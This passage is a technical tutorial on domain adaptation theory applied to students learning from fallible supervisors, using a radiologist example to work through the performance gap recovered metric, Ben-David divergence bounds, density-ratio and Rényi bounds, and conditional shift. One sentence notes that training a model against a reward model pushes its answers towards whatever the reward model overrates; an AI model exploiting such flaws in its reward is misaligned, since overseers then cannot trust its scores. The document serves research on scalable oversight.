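# Domain adaptation theory and the growth of supervisor errors outside the training distribution

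## Students, imperfect supervisors and the places where a shift can enter

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines it as the case where the possible inputs and answers stay the same and only their probabilities change. The source distribution is the one on which someone learned or gave the labels, and the target distribution is the one on which performance matters. Source labels are often wrong, although the textbook setting assumes they are correct, and a model that learns from wrong labels may reproduce the mistakes. The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them, often the more capable of the two. AI developers already train models on the judgements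 of human raters, so they need to know what happens to the raters' mistakes on inputs unlike the ones the raters saw.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like the following to explain why expert labels can become less reliable on unfamiliar data. A radiologist has learned to find tumours on images from one type of scanner. The hospital then buys a different machine, the radiologist labels a few thousand of its images, and engineers train a large image model on those labels.

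Studies of radiologists offer modest support for this. In *One-view digital breast tomosynthesis as a stand-alone modality for breast cancer detection*, six radiologists read breast examinations in several formats. The three with no experience of one-view tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that images the breast in slices, had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 69% with it and 79% with ordinary two-view mammography. The three experienced readers showed no significant difference. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the inexperienced readers were less accurate because the format was unfamiliar, not because the images were worse. A little training may not close such a gap. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers new to breast MRI still performed worse than experienced MRI readers after a one-day course.

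### Random and systematic error

The supervisor mislabels input x with probability e(x). If e(x) is the same everywhere, the error is random, as when a radiologist clicks the wrong button one time in twenty. The error is systematic if e(x) is high on an identifiable kind of input. For example, the new machine may leave a bright band at the edge of dense tissue that the radiologist mistakes for a lesion. A student with enough data can average out the random errors because nothing in an image predicts them, but it can learn "bright band means tumour" like any other rule. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) saw this difference in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* when they planted artificial errors in training labels.

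How much of the supervisors' error a student inherits also depends on what the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same mean squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

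On a distribution P, the supervisor's error rate is the average of e(x) weighted by how often each input occurs:

error rate on P = Σ P(x) · e(x)

Suppose the radiologist mislabels 4% of clear images and 30% of images with the band. If one image in ten has the band, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%. If half of them have it, the rate is 17%, even though the radiologist reads each image as before and the correct labels have not changed. If the errors were purely random, with the same rate on every image, the overall rate would not have changed.

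### Covariate and conditional shift

The bright-band example is a covariate shift, because the input frequencies P(x) change while P(y|x), the probability of each correct answer y given the input, stays fixed. In a conditional shift, which Kouw and Loog call concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. They mention a medical prognosis task in which the definition of "complications" widened between training and use. Under covariate shift, one can reweight each source example by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency, as long as the source data cover the target. Kouw and Loog point out that adapting to a conditional shift is impossible without labelled target data.

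The vocabulary varies between fields. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) matches "conditional shift" to a change in how a disease manifests in the body. It uses "annotation shift", which it matches to concept shift, for cases where two clinics would label the same image differently. With a fallible supervisor, it helps to distinguish the labels from the truth. If a trainee takes over from a senior radiologist, the labels change but the patients have the same tumours as before, so e(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.

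A change in how common each answer is, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, can reverse the best answer to the same input. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of scans with a tumour and 10% of scans without. In a hospital ward where half the patients have tumours, about 89% of scans with the shadow come from patients with tumours. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has a tumour, only about 7% do. A student that learned on the ward to answer "tumour" whenever the shadow appears will be wrong about most screening scans that show it.

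The shift caused by a new scanner is harder to classify. Castro and colleagues describe a model that learns from high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly younger men and must then work on conventional 1.5-tesla scans, with a different mix of ages. If the input is the whole image, the correct answer for each image may well stay the same, which makes this a covariate shift. But the student decides from an internal representation, a list of numbers that it computes from the image. Healthy tissue on one machine and a tumour on the other may produce nearly the same numbers. The correct answer for those numbers then differs between the machines, so the shift is conditional when the representation is treated as the input.

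### The weak-to-strong experiment and its score

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed a repeatable experiment on fallible supervisors. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They trained this supervisor on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then trained the student, a much larger pretrained model, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its performance as the ceiling for the student.

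Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found it in nearly every setting they tried, but to very different degrees. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer.

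The measure behind these fractions is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies on the same test data. In one of the team's image experiments, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. In the hospital example, if the radiologist is right on 80% of images and the image model would reach 90% with correct labels, the student's PGR is 0.5 at 85% accuracy and 0 at 80%. At 77%, the student is less accurate than the radiologist who taught it, and its PGR is −0.3.

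The ratio becomes useless when supervisor and ceiling are almost level. With the radiologist at 80.0% and the ceiling at 80.1%, a student at 81.5% gets a PGR of 15, and one at 78.5% gets −15. Something like this happens in practice: Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. They also give the plain difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, which has no denominator to go wrong. (If the ceiling falls below the supervisor, even the sign of the PGR misleads.)

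PGR is still the usual measure, and methods have nearly closed the gap on some datasets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same study, adds that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and that the second-best method made coding results worse. A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, brought no significant gain. A method can therefore nearly match training on correct labels on the data used to develop it, but lose much of that benefit on other data.

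### Where a shift can enter

The hospital has three collections of images: those the radiologist trained on, those the radiologist labels, and those the student classifies once it is in use. The original weak-to-strong experiments mostly drew all three from one distribution, which is seldom possible in real projects.

When the shift comes before labelling, the images to be labelled differ from those the radiologist trained on, as with the new scanner. The radiologist's training images are the source, the new images are the target, and the supervision itself gets worse. Jeon and colleagues built their experiments this way. In one, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled versions with blur, noise or other corruptions. The student was trained and tested on images with the same type of corruption. The PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 types.

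When the shift comes after labelling, the supervisor still labels familiar data. The radiologist competently labels images from the old machine, and the hospital then runs the student on images from the new one. The labelled images are now the source. Le and colleagues study this arrangement with preference data, training the supervisor and student on one dataset and testing on another. The same kind of shift affects medical software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when twelve sites tried Google's mammography system on live cases, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the system needed a new decision threshold. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in acquisition and processing settings across British machines, because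 software trained on one set of processed images may do less well on another.

The student can also cause the shift. Kouw and Loog give an example from predictive maintenance: engineers replace a part each time the system raises an alarm, so the machine changes from the one the system learned about. In the hospital, if the student's output decides who gets a biopsy, biopsy results exist only for the patients it flagged, and tumours of the kind it overlooks are missing from the next round of training data. Optimization has a similar effect. A reward model is a student that has learned from people's preferences to score another model's answers. Training that other model to get higher scores pushes its answers towards whatever the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues left training against a reward model for later work. A shift caused by the student is hard to study in advance, because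 the target distribution depends on the student's mistakes and nobody can sample it until the student is in use.

All of these shifts can occur in one project. A radiologist may label unfamiliar images, the hospital may use the student on images from a third machine, and the student's referrals may then change which patients come back.

### Three meanings of amplification

Papers on weak supervision often state that a shift "amplifies" the supervisor's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026), on learning when to believe a weak supervisor, summarises earlier findings by describing such errors as "catastrophically amplified under distribution shift". "Amplify" can refer to at least three comparisons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

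- Supervisor decline: the supervisor's own error rate is higher on the target than on the source.
- Student shortfall: on the target, the student's error rate is higher than its supervisor's. With the ceiling above the supervisor, this is the same as a negative PGR.
- Label harm: on the target, the student's error rate is higher than it would have been without the supervisor's labels. The size of the difference is what the transfer literature calls the negative transfer gap.

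Invented error rates for the hospital show that each can occur alone.

| What occurs | Radiologist, source | Radiologist, target | Student, target | Same model without the labels, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor decline only | 5% | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| Student shortfall only | 10% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Label harm only | 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

In the top row, the radiologist's error rate quadruples on images from the new machine. Most of the extra errors are random, though, and the student averages many of them out, so the labels are still well worth having. In the middle row, the radiologist reads images from both machines well, but the student learned only from images from the old machine and does poorly on images from the new one. The hospital would get better results by having the radiologist read the scans, if there were time. The labels still helped, since the same model without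 them errs on a quarter of the images.

PGR cannot detect the problem in the bottom row. The student makes fewer errors than the radiologist, and if the ceiling has an error rate of 4%, the PGR is a respectable 0.33. But the pretrained model would have made even fewer errors if simply asked whether an image shows a tumour. One has to test the model without training it on the labels to find this out, and calculating PGR does not require that test. Wen and colleagues include such a baseline, which uses a carefully written prompt and no training.

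The choice of baseline is a matter of judgement. A prompted model takes little work to set up, but a model trained on a handful of correct target labels is harder to beat, so label harm may show up against only one of them. Correct labels can also cause label harm. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The training shifted the models towards easy positions, and on the hard puzzles they did about as well as they had without it, or slightly worse.

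Measuring either student shortfall or label harm requires correct answers on the target. In general, no number of unlabelled images can replace them. Li and Cai prove this for linear students and squared error by constructing two hypothetical worlds with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students. In one world the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. A hospital that has only images from the new machine and the radiologist's labels for them could not tell which case it was in without some confirmed diagnoses.

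## The classical error bounds, applied to a student that copies wrong labels

Without correct answers on the target, we can't measure the student's error there, but we can sometimes prove an upper limit on it. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proved the limits that much later work builds on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still introduces domain adaptation with one of them. The theorems don't include a supervisor, but adding one takes a single extra step.

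A simplified version of the bright-band example makes each bound easy to check. Suppose the radiologist misreads every image with the band and reads all the others correctly. The band appears on 2% of images from the old machine (the source) and 40% of images from the new machine (the target). The two machines otherwise produce the same mix of images. The student learns from labelled images from the old machine and copies the radiologist's readings exactly, so it is wrong on 2% of source images and 40% of target images. A good bound on its target error should be 0.40 or slightly more.

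### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Every answer is either yes or no. Let f be the correct answer to each input, g the supervisor's answer and h the student's. Let ε_S(a, b) be the share of source inputs on which a and b differ, and ε_T(a, b) the share of target inputs on which they differ. The student's source error is ε_S(h, f), or ε_S(h) for short.

If the correct answers stay the same, an error rate can rise between source and target only because some set of inputs has become more common. The L1 divergence looks for the set B whose probability changes most:

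d₁(S, T) = 2 · max over all sets B of |S(B) − T(B)|

Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues adds this to the source error:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S, T) + labelling difference

The labelling difference is the average gap between the correct source labels and the correct target labels, taken on whichever distribution makes it smaller. In the hospital example it is zero. The set whose probability changes most is the images with the band, which go from 2% to 40%, so d₁ is 0.76 and the bound is 0.78, almost twice the true error. The whole excess comes from the factor of 2 in d₁, which a more careful last step in the proof would reduce to 1.

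Ben-David and colleagues have two other complaints about d₁. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample, because there are too many sets to check. It also includes sets that have nothing to do with the mistakes any plausible model would make. Their remedy is to consider only a class H of models, meaning all the models that the training procedure could return. The H-divergence considers only sets of inputs on which some model in H answers yes:

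d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of |S(h = yes) − T(h = yes)|

For a bound on errors, the sets of interest are those on which two models disagree, since an error is a disagreement with the truth. This gives the HΔH-divergence:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

The smallest nontrivial class for the hospital is {f, g}, which contains only the correct reading f and the radiologist's reading g. The two differ only on images with the band, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38.

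One more quantity is necessary. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and there is little hope of finding a good target model by training on the source. In the hospital λ is zero, because f belongs to the class and is always right. Theorem 2, leaving aside sampling error, is

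ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

For the hospital, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.38 + 0 = 0.40, which is exactly the student's target error.

### The proof

The proof needs only the triangle inequality for yes-or-no answers. If a and b differ on some input, any third function c must differ from at least one of them on that input. So on any distribution, ε(a, b) ≤ ε(a, c) + ε(c, b). Let j be the model in H that achieves λ.

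1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(j) + ε_T(h, j). Wherever the student is wrong on the target, either j is wrong too or the student and j disagree.
2. ε_T(h, j) ≤ ε_S(h, j) + |ε_T(h, j) − ε_S(h, j)|. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus the change between them.
3. |ε_T(h, j) − ε_S(h, j)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S, T). Both h and j belong to H, and the divergence uses the pair in H whose disagreement changes most.
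4. ε_S(h, j) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(j). Wherever the student and j disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong.

Together, the four lines bound ε_T(h) by the sum of ε_S(h), half the divergence, and ε_S(j) + ε_T(j), which is λ. In the hospital example, j is the correct reading f, and every line holds with equality. In general, any of the lines can be loose. Line 1 counts an input twice if the student and j disagree on it and j is wrong. Line 2 adds the size of the change in disagreement even if the student and j disagree less often on the target than on the source. Line 3 replaces the student and j with the worst pair in the entire class. Line 4 counts a source input twice if the student and j are both wrong about it, even though they agree on it.

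The full version of Theorem 2 uses a divergence estimated from m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. To cover the sampling error, it adds

4 · √((2d · log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′)

and then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tried their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had much too little data for meaningful numbers, and use the theory to compare one source with another.

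### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the H-divergence, one collects equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from source and target, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to guess the origin. If err is the error rate of the best classifier in H at this task, the divergence between the samples is

d_H = 2 · (1 − 2 · err)

The formula gives 0 for a classifier that does no better than a coin flip and 2 for one that never errs. In the hospital, the best classifier guesses "new machine" if the image has a band and "old machine" otherwise. It is wrong on 2% of old images and 60% of new ones, or 31% on average. The formula then gives 0.76, which is twice the 0.38 above.

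Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper, measured the divergence for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The source was text from the *Wall Street Journal* and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of turning the text into numbers:

| Representation | Divergence | Training loss | Error on biomedical text |
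|---|---|---|---|
| Three million raw features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

With the raw features, the origin classifier was wrong only about 5% of the time. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how they co-occur with words common in both kinds of text, raised that error to about 45%. Random projection made the origin of the text almost as hard to detect, but it also destroyed the information needed to tell nouns from verbs, and a low divergence is of little use if the source error is high.

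Divergence estimates from a trained classifier tend to be too low. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable, so in practice the estimate uses whatever classifier training finds, and its error is at least as high as that of the best one. The theorem also requires the HΔH-divergence, which is at least as large as the H-divergence and harder to compute. The divergence is large if a classifier easily separates old images from new ones, but it may also be large if the classifier fails, because a better one might have succeeded. The estimates are still useful for ranking sources. In the product-review experiments, sources further from the target by this measure led to higher target error.

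### Losses other than right and wrong

Some supervisors give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, for instance when people rate a chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to such cases with the discrepancy distance. For a loss function L, let L_S(h, h′) be the average loss between two models' answers on the source, and L_T(h, h′) the same on the target. Then

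disc_L(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′)|

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is half the HΔH-divergence. If the answers are ratings, it measures how much the average gap between two models' scores can change from source to target.

Their error bound uses two reference models, the best model in the class on the source, s, and the best on the target, t:

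L_T(h, f) ≤ L_S(h, s) + disc_L(S, T) + L_S(s, t) + L_T(t, f)

The loss must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. The absolute difference between two ratings meets both conditions, but the squared difference violates the triangle inequality. For example, ratings of 1 and 3 have a squared difference of 4, while the squared differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 add up to only 2.

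The bound of Mansour and colleagues can be tighter than Theorem 2. Suppose the class contains only the radiologist's reading g. The discrepancy is then zero, because the class has no second model that could differ from g. Theorem 2 gives 0.44, a source error of 0.02 plus a λ of 0.42, while their bound gives 0.40. But the hospital can't use this improvement, because the 0.40 is the last term, L_T(t, f), the error of the best available model on the target. The hospital can't calculate that error without the correct answers, which it lacks.

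### Adding the supervisor

The source error in Theorem 2 compares the student with the truth, whereas training compares it with the supervisor. The triangle inequality connects the two: ε_S(h, f) ≤ ε_S(h, g) + ε_S(g, f). Substituting this into Theorem 2 gives

ε_T(h, f) ≤ ε_S(h, g) + ε_S(g, f) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The student's target error is therefore at most its imitation error on the source, plus the supervisor's source error, plus half the divergence, plus the joint error λ. The hospital can measure the imitation error by holding back some of the radiologist's labels and comparing the student's answers with them. It can estimate the radiologist's error from biopsy results for a sample of the old images, and the divergence from unlabelled images from both machines. Only the joint error depends on correct target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible for product reviews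 because one set of positive and negative words should work for every product.

The bound is pessimistic for students that correct their supervisors. If a supervisor mislabels 5% of source inputs at random and the student learns to answer all of them correctly, the student disagrees with the supervisor on 5% of inputs. The formula adds this to the supervisor's own 5% error, giving a bound of 10% on the student's source error, although the student makes no errors. Because no term is negative, the bound cannot be lower than the supervisor's source error. It can therefore limit how much worse than the supervisor a student gets, but it cannot show that the student has improved on the supervisor's source performance.

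The triangle inequality also limits improvement in the other direction:

ε_T(h, f) ≥ ε_T(g, f) − ε_T(h, g)

A student must disagree with its supervisor on at least 10% of target inputs to beat it by ten percentage points on the target. A student that copies perfectly has the supervisor's error rate on every distribution. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) contains related results for other measures of the distance between two models' predictions, in which the imitation error and the supervisor's quality also limit the student's performance. With unlimited labels from the supervisor and no restraint on fitting them, the student's performance converges to the supervisor's. Stopping training early can leave some disagreement, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that the student disagrees on the inputs the supervisor gets wrong.

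### The supervisor's errors inside the joint error

There is another way to apply Theorem 2. One can treat g as the source labelling function, as if the radiologist's answers were by definition correct on the old machine. The source error is then just the imitation error, and the supervisor's mistakes go into the joint error:

ε_T(h, f) ≤ ε_S(h, g) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ_g, where λ_g = min over h in H of [ε_S(h, g) + ε_T(h, f)]

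Han, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments*, use this form for source data with corrupted labels. They observe that wrong labels can raise the source error and the joint error but do not affect the divergence, which depends only on the inputs. An origin classifier therefore cannot detect that a supervisor's labels are wrong.

In the hospital example, the student's imitation error is zero and half the divergence is 0.38. The correct reading f achieves λ_g, which is 0.02 because f differs from the radiologist's labels on 2% of source images and makes no target errors. The total is again 0.40. This version of the bound is never looser than the previous one, because λ_g ≤ λ + ε_S(g, f) by the triangle inequality.

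However, it is easier to misuse, because people who apply the theorem often assume that the joint error is small, and that may be false when the supervisor is fallible. Suppose the hospital keeps the old machine, so there is no shift, and its radiologist systematically misreads 20% of images. The student copies the labels perfectly. The imitation error and the divergence are both zero, but λ_g is 0.20, and so is the student's error rate. Anyone who took λ_g to be zero would wrongly conclude that the student makes no errors. Writing the supervisor's error as a separate term makes it harder to overlook.

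*A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) has a bound that makes the cost of perfect imitation explicit. With g as the source labelling function, it reads

ε_T(h, f) ≤ ε_S(h, g) + ε_T(g, f) + ε_S(g, f) + ε_T(h, g) − ε_S(h, f)

If the student copies the supervisor, so that h = g, everything on the right cancels or vanishes except ε_T(g, f), the supervisor's target error. This is the lowest value the bound can take, so a student that minimizes the bound makes all of the supervisor's target mistakes.

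### Bounds that multiply

In Theorem 2 the shift adds a fixed amount to the error, however accurate the supervisor is. Other bounds multiply the source error instead. They start from the ratio T(x)/S(x), which tells how many times more common an input is on the target than on the source. If err(x) is 1 where the student is wrong and 0 elsewhere, then

ε_T(h) = Σ S(x) · (T(x)/S(x)) · err(x) ≤ max(T/S) · ε_S(h)

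Images with the band are 20 times as common on the new machine, while all other images are 0.61 times as common. The density-ratio bound is therefore 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, which is again exact.

When a supervisor provides the labels, the ratio multiplies the sum of imitation error and supervisor error. If the student also failed to reproduce 1% of the radiologist's labels, the bound would rise to 20 × 0.03 = 0.60. This bound has no λ, but it requires the correct answers to stay the same and the source to contain every kind of input found in the target. If the new machine produces even a few images of a kind the old one never produced, the ratio is infinite.

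A single rare input with a huge ratio can make the density-ratio bound useless. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, give a family of bounds that average over the ratios. For yes-or-no errors and any α above 1,

ε_T(h) ≤ (d_α(T‖S) · ε_S(h))^((α−1)/α), where d_α(T‖S) = (Σ T(x)^α / S(x)^(α−1))^(1/(α−1))

The logarithm of d_α is the Rényi divergence, which never falls as α rises. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) notes that d_α is at most the largest density ratio. As α goes to infinity, d_α approaches that ratio and the formula becomes the density-ratio bound. With α = 2, the formula uses the second moment of the ratios. The hospital's d₂ is 0.40²/0.02 + 0.60²/0.98, or about 8.37, so the bound is √(8.37 × 0.02), or about 0.41.

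The second-moment bound is slightly looser here but more robust. Suppose the new machine produces a kind of image that makes up one in a million of the old images and one in a thousand of the new ones. The radiologist reads these images correctly. The largest ratio is now 1,000, so the density-ratio bound is 20, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The second-moment bound rises only from 0.41 to 0.43.

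Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, combine multiplication with a separate allowance for inputs that never occur in the source. Their bound concerns a collection of models from which one picks a model at random for each input. It has three parts:

- half the rate at which two randomly chosen models disagree on the target, which one can measure without labels
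- the rate at which two randomly chosen models are both wrong on the source, raised to a power and multiplied by a measure of the density ratios
- the share of target cases that the source does not cover, multiplied by the worst error rate any model in the class has on them

Suppose half the models in the collection copy the radiologist and half read every image correctly. Two random models disagree on half of the images with the band, or 20% of the target, and half of that disagreement, 0.10, counts toward the bound. Both models are wrong on a quarter of the images with the band, or 0.5% of the source, which adds another 0.10 when multiplied by the largest ratio, 20. The total, 0.20, is the collection's actual error rate. If all the models copy the radiologist, they never disagree, and the multiplied source error accounts for the whole 0.40. If a hospital trained ten students on the same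 labels and they all copied the radiologist, checking for disagreement between them would not reveal the errors.

### A larger class of models

So far the class has contained only two models, but real students come from much larger classes. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows how the measured divergence depends on the class. In one of its illustrations, a linear classifier cannot separate the source points from the target points, while a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the richer class has the larger divergence on the same data.

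In the hospital example, adding models to the class does not by itself change the result. If the machines differ only in the band, no set of images changes in frequency by more than 38 percentage points, so half the divergence cannot exceed 0.38 for any class. The bound loosens when there is a second shift unrelated to the diagnosis. Suppose a black border appears on 5% of the old machine's images and 95% of the new machine's, independently of the band, and the class gains a model k that reads images correctly when they have no border and incorrectly when they do. The models f and k disagree on 5% of the source and 95% of the target, so half the divergence rises to 0.90 and the additive bound to 0.92, although the student is unchanged and still errs on 40% of the new images.

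Training on the radiologist's labels would probably not produce k, because k contradicts almost 7% of them. The HΔH-divergence still includes k because it takes the maximum over every pair of models in the class. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reduces this problem with the disparity discrepancy, which fixes the trained student as one member of the pair and compares it with every other model in the class. The proof of Theorem 2 still holds, since line 3 involves only the student and j. In the hospital, the largest change is now in the disagreement between the student and k, which rises from 6.8% to 59%, and the bound falls from 0.92 to 0.54.

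| Bound on the student's target error | Band only, class {f, g} | Band and border, class {f, g, k} |
|---|---|---|
| L1 divergence (Theorem 1) | 0.78 | 1.82 |
| HΔH-divergence (Theorem 2) | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Disparity discrepancy | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Second moment of density ratios | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| Largest density ratio | 0.40 | 7.60 |
| True target error | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The border weakens the multiplicative bounds most, because an image with both a band and a border is 380 times as common on the new machine as on the old one. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar point about Rényi divergence, which is infinite whenever the target contains inputs that the source lacks, even if no two models in the class would ever disagree about them. The HΔH-divergence is large only where a shift coincides with disagreement between models. This is an advantage with a small class that ignores borders, but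 it mostly disappears with large neural networks, which can represent many patterns, including irrelevant ones.

### Why the location of the errors matters

For a student that copies its supervisor, there is an exact formula for the increase in error:

ε_T(g, f) = ε_S(g, f) × average of T(x)/S(x) over the supervisor's source errors

The formula holds if the correct answers and the supervisor's answers stay the same, and if the source contains every kind of input the supervisor gets wrong. The density-ratio bound replaces the average ratio over the supervisor's errors with the maximum ratio over all inputs. This is necessary only because we usually don't know where the errors are. In the version with borders, the average ratio over the radiologist's errors is still 20 because the border is unrelated to the errors, so the formula still gives 0.40, while the bound gives 7.60.

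A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor is safe to copy. Suppose a second radiologist reads every image with the band correctly but misreads 10% of the others. This radiologist's error rate is 9.8% on the old machine, compared with the first one's 2%, but 6% on the new machine, compared with 40%. A hospital that picked its supervisor by accuracy on old images would pick the first radiologist, who makes far more errors on the new machine. The second radiologist's advantage there would be even larger if their errors were random and the student averaged them out.

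The size of the shift alone is also a poor guide to the change in error. For example, surgical clips that the radiologist reads correctly, and that never occur with the band, could go from 2% of images to 40%, while the band stays as rare as before among images without clips. The largest density ratio and d₂ would again be 20 and 8.37, so the multiplicative bounds would still be 0.40 and 0.41, but the radiologist's error rate would fall from 2% to about 1.2%. The additive bound for the class {f, g} would be 0.028, because the radiologist's labels differ from the true labels on bands and not on clips.

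Mansour and colleagues use the same idea to prove that their Rényi bounds are nearly tight. They take any source distribution and any model with some errors, multiply the probability of every input the model gets wrong by a constant, and scale down the rest. The model's error rate on the resulting target distribution is close to the upper bound. The hospital's new machine is an example of this construction, with a constant of 20. So the bounds cannot be much improved for someone who knows only the error rate and the divergence, because the extra weight might fall on exactly the inputs the model gets wrong.

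Concentrated errors are also harder to clean up. Many methods for training on noisy labels assume that each input is more likely to get its correct label than any particular wrong one. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this assumption fails when a model trained on source data labels a shifted target domain. In the paper's setting, the inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each answer, and the shift moves both clouds in the same direction. The model's boundary stays put, so part of one cloud crosses it. In some region beyond the boundary, the model's labels are wrong at least 99% of the time. Common noise-robust training objectives then lead the student to the wrong answer there, even with unlimited data.

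This proof depends on both clouds moving together, and *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes such a highly structured shift as a special case. Yi and colleagues also find a partial remedy. A student tends to fit the correct labels first and may answer many mislabelled inputs correctly before it memorizes the mistakes. They prove this for a linear classifier on two well-separated clouds with at most half the labels wrong. A training penalty based on this early behaviour improved existing adaptation methods on four image benchmarks.

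Knowing where the errors are can make up for missing target labels. If the hospital checks 500 of the radiologist's readings of old images against biopsies, it should find about ten errors, a rate of 2%. Looking at those images will show that all ten have the band, and that the radiologist misread every image with the band. The hospital can then predict an error rate of about 40% on the new machine by counting how many of its unlabelled images have the band. The prediction fails if the new machine also produces kinds of image that the old one never did, because checking old images can't show how the radiologist would read those. It also fails if the correct answer for the same image has changed.

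## When the right answers change but the inputs do not

Suppose the hospital's referral guideline changes. Radiologists used to refer every patient with a certain kind of small nodule for a biopsy. New research finds that these nodules are harmless, so the correct answer for an image that shows one changes from "refer" to "don't refer". The nodules appear on 10% of images both before and after the change. The student copies a radiologist who followed the old guideline and misread 2% of images, none of which showed a nodule. Under the new guideline, the student is wrong on 12% of images.

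Nothing the hospital can calculate from its old labels and new images has changed. The student still copies the radiologist perfectly, the radiologist's error rate on the old images is still 2%, and the divergence is zero because the images come from the same distribution. Only the joint error λ increases. Any model that is right about the nodules under one guideline is wrong about them under the other, so λ rises from 0 to 0.10. The HΔH bound then gives 0.02 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.12, which is exact, but the hospital can't calculate λ unless it knows the new answers.

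A conditional shift without covariate shift occurs when the right answers change but the inputs do not. For example, if a company changes its rules on what its chatbot may say about medicines, its raters' earlier labels now reward some wrong answers to the same questions.

### Why a better algorithm cannot solve the problem

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no learning algorithm can make up for missing target labels in general. In the paper's setting, an algorithm receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. It succeeds if its target error comes close to that of the best model in the class. A small divergence and a small joint error are together enough to guarantee success. Many people who work on adaptation instead assume covariate shift, which means that the correct answer to each input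 stays the same. The theorems show that this assumption can't replace either of those conditions.

In both proofs, the inputs are points on a line. The class contains threshold models, each of which answers yes to the left of some point and no to the right.

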